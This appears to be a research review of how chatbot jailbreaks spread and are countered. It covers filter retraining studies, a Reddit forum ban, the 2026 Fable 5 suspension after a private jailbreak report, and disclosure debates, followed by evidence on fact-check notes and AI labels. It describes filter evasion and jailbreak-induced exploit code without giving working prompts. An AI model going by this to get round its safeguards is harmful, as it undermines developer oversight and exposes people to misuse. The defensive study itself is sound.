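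The average success rate of prompts from the smaller families also fell, from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November. But three of the 129 sampled, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. Developers probably find it harder to block a prompt that few people have posted.

The effect on sharing is much less clear. The earliest large family, "Basic", was last seen on 11 October 2023, 26 days before the date of the November version, so that update can't have ended it. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website before the versions it gave to developers, or people may have moved on to newer prompts. Of the 11 largest families, six last appeared before 6 November and five were still appearing afterwards. These dates show no obvious break, but 11 families are too few to settle the matter, and the collection ended only seven weeks after the update. People also keep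 posting prompts that no longer work, so even a perfect patch might barely change a collection of posts.

### A filter that went out of date

The 2023 retest measured one change by one company. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a defence falls behind if nobody updates it. The defence was a filter, a small model that checks whether each prompt is a jailbreak before the chatbot answers. A developer can retrain a filter much more often than a chatbot, whose safety training may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks.

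Testing a filter in this way requires a record of which jailbreaks people were using on each day. Without access to real user traffic, the researchers built a substitute, mostly from the votes on JailbreakChat. They found 188 archived copies of the site's data from 26 February to 27 December 2023, with 76 prompts that suited their purpose. They then turned the votes into popularity curves:

- They drew a straight line between the vote counts in one archived copy and the next to estimate the votes on the days in between. The period covers 305 days, so more than a third of the days had no copy at all.
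- They found the day on which each prompt received the most net votes, treated that as the day it appeared, and ignored any earlier votes.
- For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. Each draw had an equal chance of standing for a "novice" or an "experienced" user. Novices choose in proportion to a prompt's total net votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes.

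Suppose the site lists only two prompts. Prompt A has 900 net votes and is gaining 5 a day, while prompt B has 100 and is gaining 15 a day. A novice picks A 90% of the time, and an experienced user picks it 25% of the time. If each type of user makes half the picks, A makes up 57.5% of the sample over many draws, although people are currently more excited about B.

The votes are real, but the users are assumed, since nobody observed people choosing prompts in this way and nothing in the data supports an even split between novices and experienced users. A person can vote for a prompt once and use it many times, or use it daily without voting. Ignoring the votes before the peak also removes each prompt's early growth, which a contagion model would need. Since Shen and colleagues found no prompts added to JailbreakChat after May 2023, a prompt that first appears in this record in autumn had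 probably been available for months.

This procedure produced 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset. Most of the rest came from the collection by Shen and colleagues and are labeled with the dates people posted them. The researchers added 19,650 ordinary requests from a public log of chatbot conversations to count false alarms as well.

Researchers trained one version of the filter on the first month of data and did not update it for the remaining nine. They allowed it to flag no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests. Because jailbreaks are rare, even that limit can allow many false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the filter will wrongly flag about 1,000 ordinary requests in every million, roughly as many as the jailbreaks it catches.

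The share of jailbreaks the filter missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A second version, which the researchers retrained every week, missed only about 0.3% over the same period. It needed no human help after the first month. Each week the current filter labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next filter as if all those labels were correct. This worked as well as having people label every prompt.

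Retraining of this kind works only when new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the current filter to catch them. Any jailbreak it misses enters the next round of training as an example of a harmless request, so a poor initial filter also harms later versions. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, and allowed 1% false alarms, the filter retrained on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for the filter they never retrained.

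When the researchers tested the self-taught filter on two automated ways of generating jailbreaks that were absent from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A second system, which they call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts from a harmful answer, separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request, and tests whether that part also works with ten other forbidden requests. Unfamiliar wording matters less because the system tests what a prompt does. But it raises more false alarms, and it can react only after a jailbreak has succeeded at least once.

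### Spread against repair

These results suggest that developers can block copied and lightly edited prompts faster than the prompts spread. In the 2023 collection, prompts took an average of 23 days to reach the prompt-sharing sites from Reddit or Discord, and the larger families lasted 208 days. A developer who retrains every week and recognises a new variant in its first week will have blocked it before most of its eventual users find it. Later complaints on underground forums about short-lived jailbreaks also support this.

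*JailbreaksOverTime* tested its filter under easier conditions than a deployed filter faces, though. The people who wrote the prompts in 2023 were trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards and didn't know about this filter, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to it. Attackers facing a deployed filter notice when a prompt stops working and change it until it works again.

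The slow pace of change also comes partly from how the researchers built the data. The 3,000 draws came from only 76 prompts, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average, with a different request attached. Half of the draws favour prompts with many accumulated votes, and those totals change slowly. A popular prompt that a filter learns in the first month will therefore appear again in the ninth. But a large developer sees far more traffic than this dataset contains, which should help it catch new variants early. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

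Piet and colleagues point out that if monitoring misses a new jailbreak technique the first time, later uses will probably reveal it, provided that many people take it up. A prompt is therefore unlikely to survive long if thousands of people use it, but it may last if only a few people use it carefully. The Discord members who asked one another not to post their prompts publicly seem to have understood that secrecy helps a jailbreak keep working.

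### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest public forum for trading jailbreak prompts. PiunikaWeb reported that it had more than 229,000 users, roughly 17 times the 13,500 or so it had when Shen and colleagues collected data from it in 2023. Most users probably read prompts without posting any, since the forum's 225 jailbreak prompts in 2023 came from only 183 accounts.

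The notice that replaced the forum said only that it had broken Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its deals to supply data to AI companies, but there is no evidence for this. The forum had hosted the thread in which users altered photographs of women. According to WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, Reddit removed that material under its separate ban on intimate images made without consent.

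PiunikaWeb reported, without giving counts, that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. It also reported that, at about the same time, GitHub was removing collections of code and X had announced new terms of service, effective 15 January 2026. These terms forbid jailbreaking, "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" when the aim is to override safety controls, and X can close the accounts of people who break them.

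No study appears to have measured the ban's effect, which would be hard to separate from the effects of other events that winter. X's terms took effect one day after the company announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A drop in talk of workarounds on X in late January could come from either change, or from the press coverage and government investigations that preceded both.

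### Earlier bans on Reddit

Studies of other forums that Reddit closed give some idea of what to expect. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) examined two bans from the summer of 2015. One forum, with more than 150,000 subscribers, existed to ridicule fat people, and the other, with more than 20,000, was for racist abuse of Black people. The paper compared people who had posted in these forums with similar users who hadn't, before and after the bans. This helps separate the effects of the bans from events that affected all users. In July 2015, for example, more than 2,000 unrelated forums shut down temporarily to protest Reddit's dismissal of a popular employee, and activity fell across the site.

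More members of the banned forums abandoned their accounts than expected from the comparison users. Among those who stayed, use of the hateful words typical of the forums fell by 91% in the first group and 81% in the second, relative to the comparison users. Many moved to other parts of Reddit, but the researchers found no significant rise in hate speech there. Replacement forums appeared within days, and within weeks Reddit had banned them or they had died out.

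The study covers only what happened on Reddit. Some users regrouped on Voat, a rival site with looser rules, where the researchers found 1,536 usernames matching those of the first forum's members. They concede that Reddit had in a sense made these people "someone else's problem".

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities after they left Reddit. The members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to their own website when Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. The members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, did the same after a ban in November 2017. The researchers collected 120 days of posts from before each move and 120 days from after it. The posts per user here are calculated from their totals:

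| | On Reddit | On the new website |
|---|---|---|
| The_Donald: users | 80,002 | 38,510 |
| The_Donald: posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| The_Donald: posts per user | 37 | 69 |
| Incels: users | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Incels: posts and comments | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Incels: posts per user | 20 | 181 |

One community lost about half its users and the other about seven eighths, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also report a significant drop in posting, although total posts fell by only a tenth in one community and rose slightly in the other. They tested for a sudden change at the time of the move, so posting may have fallen sharply and then recovered.

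The remaining users posted more on average, but mainly because the most active people were the ones who moved. Individual people whose usernames matched across the two sites posted less than they had on Reddit. The smaller community of Trump supporters also began using more hostile language, while the changes among the incels were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

Reddit has also closed forums in much larger numbers. *The Great Ban* (2024) analysed 16 million comments by 17,000 users over 14 months around the closure of nearly 2,000 communities and found unwanted effects as well as the intended ones. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studies the mass closure of June 2020, when Reddit banned thousands of forums but not their users, who could keep posting elsewhere on the site under the same names.

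The case most like r/ChatGPTJailbreak is r/deepfakes, where users shared fake pornographic videos they had made with AI. It had nearly 90,000 subscribers when Reddit removed it in 2018. Vice reported that several offshoots were still up afterwards, including r/FakeApp, named after a program for making such videos. The offshoots described themselves as safe for work. So Reddit had removed the main place for sharing the videos, but a place for discussing the tool remained.

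### What a ban probably does to jailbreaks

On this evidence, closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak probably reduced the number of people who come across jailbreaks by browsing Reddit, and few of its casual readers are likely to have followed the most active members to Discord. Those active members may now be a smaller group who share more with each other and less with outsiders. Two differences from the earlier cases could change the result. The leaders of r/The_Donald set up a replacement site months in advance and advertised it at the top of the forum, whereas r/ChatGPTJailbreak reportedly got no warning, so fewer members would have known where to go. But jailbreakers had been using Discord since at least late 2022, so they didn't need to set up a new site.

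A drop in posts would be weaker evidence of reduced harm for jailbreaks than for hate forums. Hateful posts are themselves harmful, so having fewer of them after a forum closes is a gain. The harm from a jailbreak happens in a private conversation with a chatbot, and a user needs only one saved copy of the prompt, so the number of people using jailbreaks could hold steady even if the number of posts collapsed.

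Frequent patches may make a ban more effective against casual users. If prompts stop working within days or weeks, these users can't rely on saved copies and need a steady supply of new ones, which a large public forum provided. This is a plausible guess that nobody has tested.

The ban also makes jailbreaks harder for defenders to track. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that when Reddit bans a community, it also removes all the earlier posts. The forum had supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the 2023 collection, and any developer could read it. A Discord server that requires an invitation is harder to watch. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two communities partly because both had moved to public websites, and they write that studying a move to private channels would have raised extra technical and ethical problems. The people who left r/ChatGPTJailbreak have apparently moved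 to private channels, which may help to explain why nobody has counted them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In private disclosure, the person who finds a weakness tells the developer, or sometimes a government, and keeps the technique from the public. The aim is to repair the weakness before a jailbreak spreads. The most consequential case so far was in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use, for defensive security work. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable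 5's safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day of the order, argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. The company later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

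These findings come from a company defending its own product, and Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. But the comparison with other models is a sensible test, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere without one.

Anthropic still trained a new filter for the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the company sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

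The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained during the first release that the model refused too much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

The extra false alarms probably follow from what the filter looks for. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard seems to have reacted to particular prompts. Few ordinary users type anything similar, so it hardly affects them, but people could get around it with small changes of wording. Anthropic's filter targets a kind of task, which should be harder to disguise by rewording, but it also catches some of the similar tasks that ordinary programmers do every day. Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, and the company did not say how well the filter works against variations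 of it.

The episode provides very little evidence on whether disclosure limits spread, because the technique had not circulated publicly and nobody could use the model for most of the time between report and repair. The suspension may have prevented some misuse in those 19 days, but it also cut off every legitimate user. The speed of the repair would matter much more in the normal case, where a developer keeps the model in service while repairing the filter.

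Anthropic responded differently to a public claim from the same period, when an AI researcher posted what he presented as a bypass of Fable 5. The company told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the model had kept responding after refusing in conversation, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and that separate filters enforce the protections against the most dangerous uses. Readers could examine the public post and judge this for themselves, which they can't do with the Amazon report.

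### Scoring how easily people can get a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level. Discoverability, which measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, is the most relevant to spread. A public technique gets the highest score, and a technique gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work and/or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

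Under that wording, the same jailbreak can qualify for both the highest discoverability score and a score of zero. It gets the highest score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if the only person known to have found it is a trusted reporter who is keeping it private. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for one model by combining mostly public techniques at random, so somebody else could soon find a weakness that one researcher has reported in confidence. A developer who scored such a jailbreak at zero might take longer to fix it than it should.

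A jailbreak's severity on the scale can also change while the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing. The score rises as a technique becomes easier to obtain and falls as other tools improve. Anthropic's rules give the second effect priority, so a jailbreak that offers no gain in capability scores zero however many people have it.

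Anthropic says it will begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a programme for reports about Fable 5 on HackerOne, a service through which companies receive reports of security flaws. A severity scale like this gives researchers a reason to report privately, because confidentiality helps to keep the risk low. But if a company ignores a private report, the scale also gives the researcher a reason to publish, because posting the technique raises its score and increases the pressure to act.

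### The case for publishing

Researchers who report jailbreaks privately don't always get a reply. Shen and colleagues reported the jailbreaks they had collected in 2023 to OpenAI, FlowGPT and three makers of open models (ZhipuAI, Databricks and LMSYS). Only LMSYS had acknowledged the disclosure by the time they submitted their paper, although they also write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. OpenAI's November update blocked most of the prompts they tested, but there is no evidence that their report led to it, because the prompts were all on public sites that OpenAI could read.

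Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find. Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsible public disclosure does more good than harm, because a published report helps people fix a flaw more than it helps others exploit it. Researchers usually tell the maker first and publish once a fix exists. The US government has taken a similar position on software vulnerabilities.

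Publication also improves defences. The filter in *JailbreaksOverTime* learned from prompts that people had posted openly, and without public archives the researchers couldn't have measured how quickly it went out of date. Piet and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that the benefits of documenting techniques that are already public clearly outweigh the risks. This argument is persuasive for old prompts but doesn't cover new ones. Shen and colleagues go somewhat further, arguing that raising awareness matters more than the risk of misuse because it tells developers what to defend against.

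Outsiders also need some published detail to check what companies and governments say. In the Fable 5 case, the government treated a technique as a threat to national security, while the company called it routine defensive work. Without seeing the report, the public can't tell whether one of them badly misjudged the technique's importance or they used very different standards. Government testers examined the new filter, but Anthropic, not the government, published their verdict.

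A software company can usually correct faulty code and protect everyone who installs the patch from that flaw, but a jailbreak patch blocks only a technique and some of its variants. Publishing the exact wording after the patch therefore still gives people a starting point for the next version. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and it thinks no model can be made fully resistant. A published technique keeps working indefinitely against downloaded copies of open-weight models.

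Much of this disagreement is about whether to publish the exact wording of prompts. A researcher can describe the type of weakness, the models it affects and how often it succeeds, while giving the working prompt only to developers and government testers. Other researchers can then look for similar weaknesses, and casual users get nothing they can paste into a chatbot. Skilled attackers may still work out the prompt from the description, just as they sometimes build attacks from public reports of software flaws, but this would take some time, during which a developer who already has the prompt can finish the repair.

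## Trials of fact-check notes, labels and removal

Platforms can attach a correction to a false image, label it as AI-made, show it to fewer people or delete it. The best evidence is on corrections, because X publishes data on its Community Notes, including when each one appeared. Most of the evidence on labels comes from surveys, and there is very little independent evidence on removal.

### Reposts after a note appears

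Posts with visible notes are more popular to begin with, so comparing them with posts that have no notes would be misleading. Researchers have to estimate how far the same post would have spread without its note.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on which volunteers had proposed notes between March and June 2023. Raters found a note helpful on 6,757 of them, so X displayed it. For each of these posts, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, with weights chosen to closely match the post's views, likes, replies and reposts in the hours before the note. The estimated effect of the note is the gap between the post and its control afterwards. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier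 than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's life | Share of activity still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

The last column is the second figure in each row divided by the first. On average, a post had already collected about three quarters of its reposts when the note appeared, so even a large cut in later reposts reduced the total only modestly.

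Notes reduced views much less than they reduced reposts. X states that a note does not affect whether the platform shows a post, so feeds can keep showing it to people who then choose not to share it. Slaughter and colleagues warn that these views still matter, because people who doubt a false claim when they see it may become more likely to believe it later.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a larger effect with a different method. They collected 237,677 English posts from October 2022 to June 2024, of which 36,073 had a visible note. They paired the posts that had visible notes with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups, a design called difference-in-differences. Notes cut reposts by an average of 62.0% over the 12 hours after they appeared, with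 the reduction growing from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% by the twelfth. However, notes prevented only 15.3% of reposts over the first 36 hours after a post was published.

Most of the gap between 46% and 62% probably comes from the studies covering different periods. Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% after 21 months. Their estimates for March to June 2023 range from 46% to 55%, close to Slaughter's.

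Neither team could assign notes at random. Posts whose notes did not get enough support from raters may be less clearly false, and people might have stopped sharing the clearly false ones anyway. Slaughter and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis using only controls whose notes had scored highly, and reached the same conclusions. X did run a randomised test when it introduced the system, and found that people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. X was testing its own product, but the result is consistent with both studies.

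Notes also lead people to delete their posts. A note appears once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so posts whose notes score just above or below that threshold should otherwise be similar. Comparing these posts, Chuai and colleagues estimated that a visible note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post.

### Why the roll-out showed no drop

An earlier study by Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, analysed 30,267 tweets from July 2021 to April 2023 and did not find a fall in total engagement. During that time, Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States (October 2022) and then worldwide (December 2022).

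The researchers found no significant effect of the American roll-out when they compared misleading tweets directly with truthful ones. Retweets of misleading tweets with helpful notes did fall by 35.5% relative to misleading tweets whose notes hadn't won approval. But retweets of tweets that volunteers had marked as not misleading fell by 39.5% in the same comparison, although those tweets carried no visible correction, so something else had evidently changed on the platform.

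The researchers suspected that notes came too late. After the American roll-out, a note took 2.85 days on average to appear, and after the worldwide one it took 2.23 days. Earlier research had found that a typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes.

A note can nearly halve later sharing but barely change the total if most reposts happen before it appears. For example, suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and half of the remaining reposts arrive every six hours, roughly the pace that Chuai and colleagues found in their later study. Suppose also that a note cuts all later reposts by 46%.

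| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Reposts still to come without a note | Reposts prevented | Cut in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 206 | 794 | 365 | 37% |
| 6 hours | 500 | 500 | 230 | 23% |
| 12 hours | 750 | 250 | 115 | 12% |
| 18 hours | 875 | 125 | 58 | 6% |
| 24 hours | 938 | 63 | 29 | 3% |

In the later data, the median note appeared after 18.1 hours. Real posts don't fade smoothly, and some revive, so the measured effects at that stage are somewhat larger than a smooth decline would imply. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut a post's total reposts by 24.9% if they appeared within 12 hours, by 12.3% if they took 12 to 23 hours, and by 0.1% if they took more than 47 hours. Posts with these late notes got more views and replies afterwards than their controls, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

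The roll-out study also couldn't have detected an effect of this size. Its estimate for the American roll-out was 17% fewer retweets, relative to truthful tweets, with a margin of error from 41% fewer to 17% more. A true cut of 12% or 15% is well within that range, so "no evidence of a reduction" is a fair description of the result, but it doesn't show that notes have no effect.

Chuai and colleagues also estimated from their later data that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. This assumes that a very early note would deter people from reposting as much as the later ones did.

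### Notes written by AI

X has tried to speed up the system by letting AI write notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI writers that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in a year. In June 2026, a single AI writer that they had built supplied 52% of helpful notes. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

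The AI writer finds posts through lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as questions to Grok. The median post reaches the largest of these lists about three hours after publication. On the timeline above, a note that appeared then would prevent about a third of reposts. But a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, which volunteers can take hours to supply. Miller and colleagues don't report how long notes take to appear, and they didn't measure whether the extra notes reduced reposts.

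X extended the approach in February 2026 with Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Notes on AI-made posts

None of these studies reports a separate effect for AI-made posts. The closest result is from Slaughter and colleagues, who found that notes cut reposts most when the volunteer had ticked a box for altered media or for misleading satire. Notes also had more effect on posts with a picture or video than on text-only posts. These results are encouraging for notes on AI fakes, but the data end in June 2023, and "altered media" includes photographs that people edited by hand.

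Few AI fakes get a visible note. In the platform records, raters reached a verdict on about 30% of AI-made images and 36% of AI-made videos that had at least one proposed note. Notes judged "not helpful" stay hidden. Chrysidis and colleagues report that raters found 69% of notes on AI-made images and 81% of notes on AI-made videos helpful. If these shares apply to the notes with verdicts, multiplying the two figures suggests that about 21% of the images and 29% of the videos had a visible correction. Including fakes on which nobody proposed a note would lower the share further.

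If notes appear on a quarter of the AI fakes that volunteers have noticed and prevent 15% of reposts of the posts they appear on, they prevent roughly 4% of all reposts of those noticed fakes. Faster notes could raise the 15% considerably, but the total effect would still depend on how many fakes get a note.

### Beliefs about labelled images

Adding an AI label takes less work than writing a fact-check note because nobody has to investigate the claim. The label shows how a picture was made, but not whether the accompanying claim is true, since genuine photographs and AI illustrations can both appear with true or false claims.

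Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people distinguish between an image being AI-made and a claim being false. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union social media posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images, and asked which claims were true. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made image, and a third group saw the label missing from some AI-made images and wrongly added to some real photographs.

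People rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-made images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a weak sign that it was true.

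People in the group with faulty labels were more likely to believe false claims with AI-made images than people whose labels were accurate, as one would expect if people take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. This matters because no platform labels every fake. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, raises the same two concerns, that labels reduce belief in true information and that labelling only some AI media has its own risks.

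The effects were small, however, and the setting was artificial. Most people on social media don't stop to judge whether each post is true, so they may not notice a label. The researchers also had to write their own true claims for the AI images because they couldn't find enough real examples.

Results for text are more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made people rate content as less accurate and less interesting, but didn't change their support for the policy it described. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested 1,601 Americans with messages about public policies and found that labels didn't significantly change how persuasive or accurate people considered the messages, although nearly everyone believed the labels. An experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief,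 found that AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. The results may differ partly because of the subject, since people may trust AI on science and distrust it on news. These results don't support using one label for every kind of content and expecting it to reduce belief in falsehoods.

### Labels and sharing

AI labels have little or no effect on whether people say they would share something. In the experiment with policy messages, labels didn't significantly change people's willingness to share, and the small drop for AI-labelled headlines in an earlier study could have been due to chance. But in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people, described in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, people said they would engage less with posts labelled as AI-made. These experiments used Instagram profiles rather than news. Sørensen, writing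 for Copenhagen Business School about its research, reports that the drop was largest for emotional content.

The best evidence on audience behaviour comes from TikTok, which began requiring creators to disclose AI content. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to posts before and after the rule. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Disclosure cut likes by 7% to 8%, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. In experiments, Carney and colleagues traced the drop to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort.

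That explanation doesn't easily apply to fakes. Someone who follows a favourite creator may feel let down by an AI video, but a person who reposts a fake missile strike has usually never heard of the account that posted it. Likes are also only a rough guide to reposts. Still, the result gives honest creators a reason not to disclose AI use, because a label loses them some of their audience.

### How many fakes carry a label

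Labels can work only if platforms apply them. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Three of the researchers then examined 500 of the posts closely. Among the 400 from searches on risky subjects, they found 43 deepfakes (realistic synthetic content that could pass as genuine). Platforms had labelled only 14 of these, or 33%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere between about 20% and 48% through chance alone. The median view count across all the deepfakes they identified was 160,000.

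To test detection directly, the researchers also used ten popular AI tools on 21 September to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to each platform. Most of the files carried hidden markers that identify AI content, and nobody had tried to remove them, so these were easy cases. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17.

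Disclosure reduced likes on TikTok by 7% to 8%. If labeling a fake reduced its reposts by the same amount, and a third of fakes carried a label, reposts of all fakes would fall by about 2.5%. This estimate is generous in one respect, because viewers must open the post's description to see some labels. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels were directly visible.

### Rules and laws in late 2026

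Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content, though Instagram's rule covers video and audio but not still images. X offers a label but doesn't require it, and bans certain kinds of deceptive synthetic media. All four also add some labels automatically. These were the rules in August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, and platforms change them often.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on two groups:

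- Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable markers in what their systems produce. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply, until 2 December.
- People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which probably covers many of the people who post fakes.

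A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so but doesn't require it. China and California have also passed laws on marking AI content.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Article 50 reduces the spread of fakes, and it would be early to try. Rijsbosch and colleagues did their study within two months of the article taking effect, while older systems were still exempt. They found that newer posts were more likely to have labels, but the rise could reflect more AI content, better detection or more honest creators as well as the law. They didn't test whether the labels affected sharing.

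Rules on payment might matter more, since X can pay someone for posting a spectacular fake before any note appears. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a review of 40 platforms that lists limits on earnings among the ways platforms govern AI content. No study seems to have tested whether such limits reduce how many fakes people make or how far they spread.

### Removal, ranking and friction

Deleting a post stops all its later views and reposts, so it limits the post's spread more than a note added at the same time. But deletion is subject to the same delay. In the timeline above, deleting the post after 18 hours would prevent 12.5% of its reposts, compared with 6% for a note added then. A note added after six hours would prevent 23%, more than deleting the post after 18 hours.

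Platforms publish too little for outsiders to judge how well removal works. The Digital Services Act requires them to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.3% of Instagram's decisions from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that Instagram removed the content or showed it to fewer people in nearly all of these cases. The database doesn't show how many fakes Instagram missed or how many people had already seen the ones it removed. When the researchers checked their 75 deepfakes again two to four weeks later, three had disappeared from TikTok and one from Instagram. They couldn't tell whether the platform or the poster had deleted them.

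Ranking a post lower leaves it up but shows it in fewer feeds. This could complement notes, which cut reposts by nearly half but views by only an eighth, if platforms lowered a post's ranking as soon as raters approved a note. Only the platforms can test this properly, by randomly showing the same fake to fewer people in some regions or groups, and no such results are public.

Friction means adding a step before someone can share a post, such as a screen that asks whether they have read the article. The accuracy prompts in the earlier experiments are a mild form of friction and had a small effect. Large Facebook cascades spread more slowly when taking part required more effort, but that comparison was between different kinds of post, so it doesn't show how much an extra click would slow a given post.

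### Combining remedies

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated the effects of several remedies, alone and together. They built a model of viral spread based on ideas from infectious disease and fitted it to 10.5 million tweets about false stories from the 2020 US election. They then estimated what would have happened under remedies such as deleting posts, slowing the spread of fast-growing ones, nudging people to share less and banning accounts. They concluded that these remedies are unlikely to work well alone but that a combination could reduce misinformation substantially.

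The branching arithmetic used earlier shows why. If each remedy makes people 10% less likely to pass a post on and R is 0.9, one remedy cuts the average cascade from 10 posts to 5.3, and three cut it to 2.9. If R is 0.5, three remedies cut it only from 2 posts to about 1.6.

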